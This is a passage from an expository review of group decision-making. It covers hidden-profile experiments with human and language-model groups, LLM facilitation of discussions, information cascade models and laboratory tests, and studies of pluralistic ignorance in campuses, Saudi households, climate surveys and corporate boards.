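Disagreement can help, despite the disappointing result in the student-president experiment. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem with four candidates. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did better even when all of them were wrong, and better still when one member already favoured the right candidate. Groups that disagreed discussed the case more intensively and focused somewhat less on shared facts. Their disagreement was genuine, since members had formed different opinions from the facts they had read, so asking someone to object for the sake of it may not have the same effect.

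Payment is a less promising remedy. John Lightle, John Kagel and Hal Arkes reported in 2009 that groups with money at stake still had trouble with hidden profiles. They attributed much of the trouble to faulty memory, and people cannot share what they have forgotten, even for a reward. Members also had to rely on memory in the student-president experiment, because the researchers took back the descriptions before the discussion began.

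Improving the group's procedure has had more success. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three choose among candidates for a faculty job in an online chat. Each member's information favored a different candidate, and everyone earned a bonus if all three chose the best one. Without help, 32.6 percent of the groups did so, about the rate expected if each group had agreed on a candidate picked at random.

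In the other groups, a language model summarized what people had mentioned, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly, but it was not given the right answer. The success rate rose to 56.5 percent, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 unshared facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without help. The average with private messages was 1.9, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

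So the groups with private messages improved just as much without clearly sharing more. The scoring may explain part of this. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously on someone. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of summaries, prompts and objections, because the model used all of them. In an earlier experiment by Mohammed Alsobay and colleagues, a language model got people to share more information, but their final decisions did not improve, according to *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026).

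### Groups of language models

Researchers have also given hidden profiles to groups made up only of language models. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Each model acts as several "agents", which receive different facts, exchange messages and then vote.

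In one task, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The first two leaders' facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two leaders' facts rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. This task is harder than counting points for Ann and Ben because each leader's fact looks unimportant until someone combines it with another.

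The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. They included GPT-4.1, several versions of GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. On average the groups were right 30.1 percent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in groups, at 67.1 percent. Discussion did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy.

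Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 96 people in groups of four. The table shows what percentage of individual answers were correct.

| | Partial facts, before discussion | Partial facts, after discussion | All the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed a little over half of the gap for people and just under a third for GPT-4.1. Each person could earn a dollar for a correct answer and another if their whole group was right, so they too had a financial reason to pool their facts.

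To find out where the agents went wrong, the researchers had each one state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7 to 92.6 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they had them. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, by contrast, found that people kept their first preferences even after a full exchange of information.

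Milder measures helped less. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that others might hold different information raised their accuracy on three tasks to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Longer discussions did not reliably help, as accuracy was 23.3 percent after 15 rounds of messages and 13.3 percent after 20. Instructing one agent to oppose the others roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, to 49.2 percent, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

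A short structured exchange worked much better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0 percent on the 18 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7 percent and Flash-Lite 74.3 percent. The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting scores were unusually low. With ordinary discussion, Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 17.3 percent on these 18 tasks, compared with 55.0 percent on the full set.

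Newer models have the same trouble when nobody structures the discussion. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents taking turns in a fixed order solved 43.1 percent of HiddenBench, compared with 95.4 percent when every agent had all the facts. The researchers then added a controller that chose who should speak next and whether to ask for new evidence, a clarification or a challenge to the favourite. With the best versions of the controller, the groups solved every task. Its designers knew that the answer depended on private facts and wrote its requests accordingly, whereas the chair of an ordinary meeting may not know this.

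DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did worse in the discussions run by Imel and colleagues. Its groups voted correctly 24.6 percent of the time after two rounds, compared with 89.7 percent for the same model with all the facts. The agents stated only 1.7 percent of their private facts in full, though this count could miss paraphrases. They were told to keep each message to one or two sentences, which probably made it harder to share facts.

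Some newer models select what they share in the way Stasser and Titus described. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a hiring task. The models that reason at length before answering tended to share facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that pointed to the right one. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion. When the researchers turned off or reduced reasoning in six of the models, all six gained more from discussion.

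These results show that a group can miss a hidden profile without friendship, a domineering leader or fear for anyone's career. They also suggest that poor memory is not a complete explanation, since the agents had their facts in front of them throughout. The results are weaker evidence about why people fail. Language models may have picked up human habits of discussion from the human writing they learn from, and the forced-disclosure test suggests that they handle a full set of facts differently from people.

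### How often do shared facts mislead?

All these experiments are slanted by design, because the researchers choose the facts so that the ones everyone knows favor the wrong answer. For most of HiddenBench, Li and colleagues also selected tasks by how agents performed on them. They had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidate tasks and kept the 57 on which its agents usually failed with partial facts and usually succeeded with all of them. The low scores before discussion therefore result from the selection, and only the failure to recover afterwards is a finding.

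In everyday decisions, shared facts may well be a better guide than unshared ones. People often know the same thing because it is important, or because several of them have checked it. A group that relies on such facts will save time and usually do well.

Imel and colleagues tested what happens without the slant. They wrote 60 decision problems and varied whether the helpful, misleading and irrelevant facts were each shared or private. A language model then decided from a shortened record of the discussion. When the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, a record that prioritised the rarest facts led to the right answer at least 90 percent of the time. When this was reversed, the same rule succeeded only 18 to 40 percent of the time. Averaged over all the arrangements, it did no better than choosing facts at random. A chair who always favours facts that only one person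 knows would presumably run the same risk. Asking everyone for all the relevant facts is safer advice because it does not depend on which ones mislead.

Studies of medical teams come closer to real decisions. In the 1990s James Larson, Caryn Christensen and colleagues formed teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student. Each member watched a slightly different recording of an interview with a patient, and the team then met to make a diagnosis. The teams mentioned shared findings earlier and more often than unshared ones, although the residents, who led the teams, repeated more of the unshared findings as the discussion went on. In a later study the teams made more diagnostic errors when the case was a hidden profile, so medical training and a familiar task evidently do not remove the problem.

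But the researchers chose which findings each doctor saw, so we cannot tell from these studies how many real patients present a hidden profile. To find out, researchers would have to record what each team member knew before ordinary meetings, then check how often the pooled facts favoured a different diagnosis from the shared ones.

Disasters provide examples of groups missing what their members know, but they do not show how often this happens. Córdova and colleagues cite the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which found that several American agencies had held clues to the plot but none had put them together. Investigators looked for those clues because the attacks had happened, and the same problem weakens Janis's cases.

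Hidden profiles could matter a good deal even if they are uncommon. Organizations often bring specialists together because each knows something the others do not. If the facts they share already point to the right choice, the meeting adds little beyond reassurance. It can improve the decision when combining what each member knows would change the answer, but the experiments find that unstructured discussion fails most often in those cases.

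## Models, laboratory tests and surveys: information cascades and pluralistic ignorance

Members of a hidden-profile group can tell each other what they know. Often, though, people see only what others do, such as how colleagues vote or whether anyone objects, and have to guess the reasons. In an information cascade, people draw sensible conclusions from others' choices but can still all end up wrong. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when people draw the wrong conclusion about what others think.

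### How a cascade forms

Economists introduced the cascade model in two independent papers in 1992, Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. The second used a simpler model to explain why mass behaviour is uniform but can change suddenly.

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each doctor has a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees, which is right two-thirds of the time. Each also sees what earlier doctors chose. A doctor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own signal.

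The first doctor has only her signal, so her choice reveals it. If the second doctor's signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the evidence is tied and he follows his own signal, so his choice reveals his signal too.

Now suppose both adopted. The third doctor knows that they had favourable signals. If hers is unfavourable, it cancels one of theirs and leaves one favourable signal, so the treatment still has a two-thirds chance of being better. She therefore adopts the treatment regardless of her own signal. The fourth doctor knows this, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. He adopts too, and so does everyone after him.

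If the first two doctors disagree, their signals cancel out and the third starts afresh. The chance that two doctors in a row are both right is 4/9, that both are wrong 1/9, and that they split 4/9. A right cascade is therefore four times as likely as a wrong one each time, and the probability that the queue eventually settles on the wrong choice is 1/5. For signals that are right with probability *p*, it is

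(1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

| Doctors who have chosen | Right cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 4 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 10 | 79% | 20% | 2% |
| Any number, in the long run | 80% | 20% | 0% |

A longer queue does not help, because on average only 3.6 doctors use their own signals before a cascade starts. If 101 doctors instead wrote down their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

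The loss is much smaller in a small committee. If five people with these signals vote in turn, the majority is wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent in a secret ballot. With eleven people, the figures are 20 and 12 percent. Cascades are therefore a more serious problem for large groups, or for a whole profession, than for a five-person board.

The result also depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. In the 1992 version by Bikhchandani and his co-authors, people toss a coin, which raises the chance of a wrong cascade from 1/5 to 2/7 because the second person's choice no longer reliably reveals his signal. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, points out that a slightly overconfident second person would follow his own signal instead of tossing the coin, which would help everyone after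 him.

### Fragile cascades and reputational cascades

Even after a thousand doctors have copied the first two, the evidence behind their choices is still two favourable signals. Suppose a journal then publishes an unfavourable result that is as reliable as one doctor's private signal. If the next doctor's own signal is also unfavourable, she counts two signals on each side and rejects the treatment. Her choice depends on her own evidence again, so the cascade has ended.

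A few public signals can therefore make the right cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in 1992 that, when private signals are right three times in four, the chance of being in the right cascade after 1,000 people is 81 percent. If an average of ten public signals appear along the way, the chance rises to 98 percent.

Their real-world examples are less convincing. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers using hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, then fell to 3 percent two years later, when the villagers decided it tasted worse. A cascade may have driven the rise, but growers who disliked the corn would have given it up without one.

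Cascades can start even sooner if the best-informed person goes first. If the first doctor's signal is slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second will defer to her, and so will everyone after, so all their decisions will depend on one signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in inverse order of seniority, and that some courts still do. Leaders therefore have another reason to speak late, even if nobody is afraid of them.

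People may also follow earlier speakers to protect their standing. Sunstein and Hastie (2014), in *Garbage in, garbage out?*, call this a reputational cascade. A junior doctor might think one treatment is worse than another but adopt it because her seniors did and she does not want to look foolish. Her choice hides her evidence just as it would in an information cascade, but she still believes that evidence.

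The two kinds of cascade need different remedies. New evidence can easily break an information cascade, but may do nothing to a reputational one, because its members already have doubts. Conformity enforced by penalties also becomes harder to break as more people conform. A secret ballot would let the junior doctor vote as she thinks. It would not help people in an information cascade if they had already seen how others chose, because they would sincerely vote the same way.

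### What people do in cascade experiments

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with marbles. One urn held two light marbles and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters rolled a die to choose an urn. Six students took turns drawing a marble privately, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it came from. They earned two dollars for a correct guess. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made one possible.

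Most cascades form when they should, but participants in experiments still follow others less often than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 cascade experiments with almost 30,000 decisions. He used the data to estimate, for each situation, whether people would earn more by following their own signal or by going against it. On average, participants went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. The third doctor with an unfavourable signal faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so an average participant in her place would be close to undecided.

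In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) reanalysed nearly the same data as Weizsäcker, who had estimated the signals' reliability from the draws that happened to occur. They used the true probabilities instead and still found a bias toward one's own signal, but a smaller one. When following others was the better choice, participants did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Weizsäcker's analysis. Participants still earned 87 percent of what they could have earned in those situations, because most of their mistakes cost them little.

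Some of this apparent stubbornness may be generosity. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, ran two queues side by side and made only one queue's guesses public. People whose guesses others would see went against their own signals less often than people whose guesses stayed private, at least when the gain from following the herd was fairly small. They seem to have understood that following their own signals would help those behind them. Long runs of agreement in these experiments also contained more information than the model predicts, because participants did not simply copy earlier guesses.

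Both findings suggest that cascades are less harmful than the model predicts, but they may also be harder to break. In one laboratory experiment, participants with much better information than the people before them often followed the herd when they should have broken the cascade.

Cascades are harder to identify outside the laboratory because researchers cannot see people's private signals. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients turn down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. They also cite a field experiment in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices over their own signals. These examples are more persuasive evidence of cascades than changes in fashion, but people also often agree because they have seen the same evidence or share the same interests.

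In a later version of the review, Bikhchandani and colleagues report that imitation and slow learning occur in a wide range of models, but that a permanent wrong cascade requires more specific conditions. One is that people have only a few options. If the doctors stated probabilities instead of choosing yes or no, the second doctor would say 80 percent after two favourable signals. A third with an unfavourable signal would say 67 percent, and everyone could tell what she saw. Finer choices do not always help, though, because people may settle too soon on an attractive compromise. Another condition is that nobody ever receives overwhelming evidence, because anyone who did would break a wrong cascade.

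The model also assumes that people cannot explain their choices. A committee member can say, "I'm voting yes, but my own evidence was against it," which keeps the information available to the group, although the hidden-profile experiments suggest that members often won't do this. The model therefore fits a roll-call vote better than an open discussion.

Imitation can help even when people have all the evidence. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) compared groups who saw everyone's signals with groups who also saw everyone's past choices. The choices added no evidence about the right answer, yet people who saw them chose correctly more often. Presumably some participants interpreted the signals better than others and were worth copying.

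### When most people misjudge what most people think

Someone in an information cascade thinks the popular choice is probably right, whereas in pluralistic ignorance most people privately reject it. Each person sees the others going along, as Harvey's family did on the way to Abilene, and concludes that the others favor it.

The best-known study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), asked Princeton students how comfortable they and the average student felt with students' drinking habits. On an 11-point scale, the mean rating was about 5.3 for themselves and about 7.0 for the average student. Prentice and Miller also followed a group of students from September to December. The men's own attitudes, but not the women's, moved toward what they had wrongly taken to be the norm, so a mistaken belief about a norm can help to make it true.

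The gap alone could also have arisen because students understated their own comfort with drinking to seem sensible to the researchers. The change among the men is harder to explain that way, but that result comes from a small sample.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) provides stronger evidence from an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men attended sessions of about 30 people from the same neighbourhoods. Asked privately, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that about 63 percent of the others in the room would agree. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session.

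All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. More wives of informed men were also working outside the home, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

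Because the researchers chose at random whom to inform, the correction must have caused the difference in sign-ups. But the average man already thought a majority agreed with him and only underestimated its size. So the experiment shows that underestimating others' support can keep people from acting, even without pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

Correcting beliefs doesn't always change behaviour much. Many universities have tried to reduce drinking by telling students how much their peers really drink. In a 2015 Cochrane review, David Foxcroft and colleagues concluded that the effects were too small to matter in practice. The Saudi men had a specific, immediate opportunity and were worried about what neighbours would think, whereas a student who learns that others drink less than he thought may still enjoy drinking.

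### Why surveys can exaggerate the gap

Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues (2024) surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*. They asked whether people would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country would do the same. Worldwide, 69 percent said they would give, but the average guess was 43 percent. People underestimated others' willingness to give in every country.

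This looks like pluralistic ignorance on a huge scale, but respondents could say yes without paying anything, and many who said yes might not give the money. If respondents suspected this of their compatriots, their guesses may have been closer to the truth than the 69 percent. A large sample cannot remove this problem, because it affects the answers in every country.

Uncertainty can also produce a gap between actual and perceived support, because people who have no idea often answer "about half". Suppose 87 percent of a population support something, three-quarters of people know this and the rest guess 50 percent. The average guess will be 78 percent, although nobody has inferred anything from others' behaviour. Where true support is low, the same habit makes the average guess too high.

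Another cause is projection, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. Suppose 70 percent of people support a policy. The supporters correctly guess that 70 percent do, but the opponents project their own view and guess 30 percent. The average guess is 58 percent, so people seem to underestimate support even though the majority guessed correctly. To find pluralistic ignorance, researchers need to report the majority's guesses separately and check whether its members think they are in the minority.

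The Saudi study avoided several of these problems. The men guessed the answers of people in the same room, so the researchers could check the guesses exactly. The researchers also rewarded accurate guesses. They estimated support with a method that hid each man's answer, and still found that a large majority agreed.

### From populations to committees

James Westphal and Michael Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards*, studied groups more like those that interested Janis. They surveyed outside directors, who are not company employees, at medium-sized American firms. When firms were doing badly, directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about the company's strategy. Where this misjudgement was greater, directors were less likely to voice their concerns and the company was more likely to keep its strategy.

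This is better evidence about committees than any national survey, but it is still correlational. Directors who said little may have had weaker doubts than they reported, and boards that misjudged their members' opinions may have differed in other ways from boards that did not.

A director also knows far more about eight colleagues than a citizen knows about millions of strangers. She has watched them argue for years and can call them before the meeting. This should make large errors less common in committees than in populations. But she also sees her colleagues' silence directly, and may mistake it for agreement when they are silent for the same reason she is.

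An anonymous poll before the discussion would tell the directors where they all stand, much as the researchers told the men in Riyadh. But those men could then act on their own, without speaking in front of the others. A director who learns that most of the board shares her doubts may still say nothing if the chief executive does not share them and has influence over her reappointment. She would be judging her colleagues correctly and staying quiet only because speaking could put her reappointment at risk.
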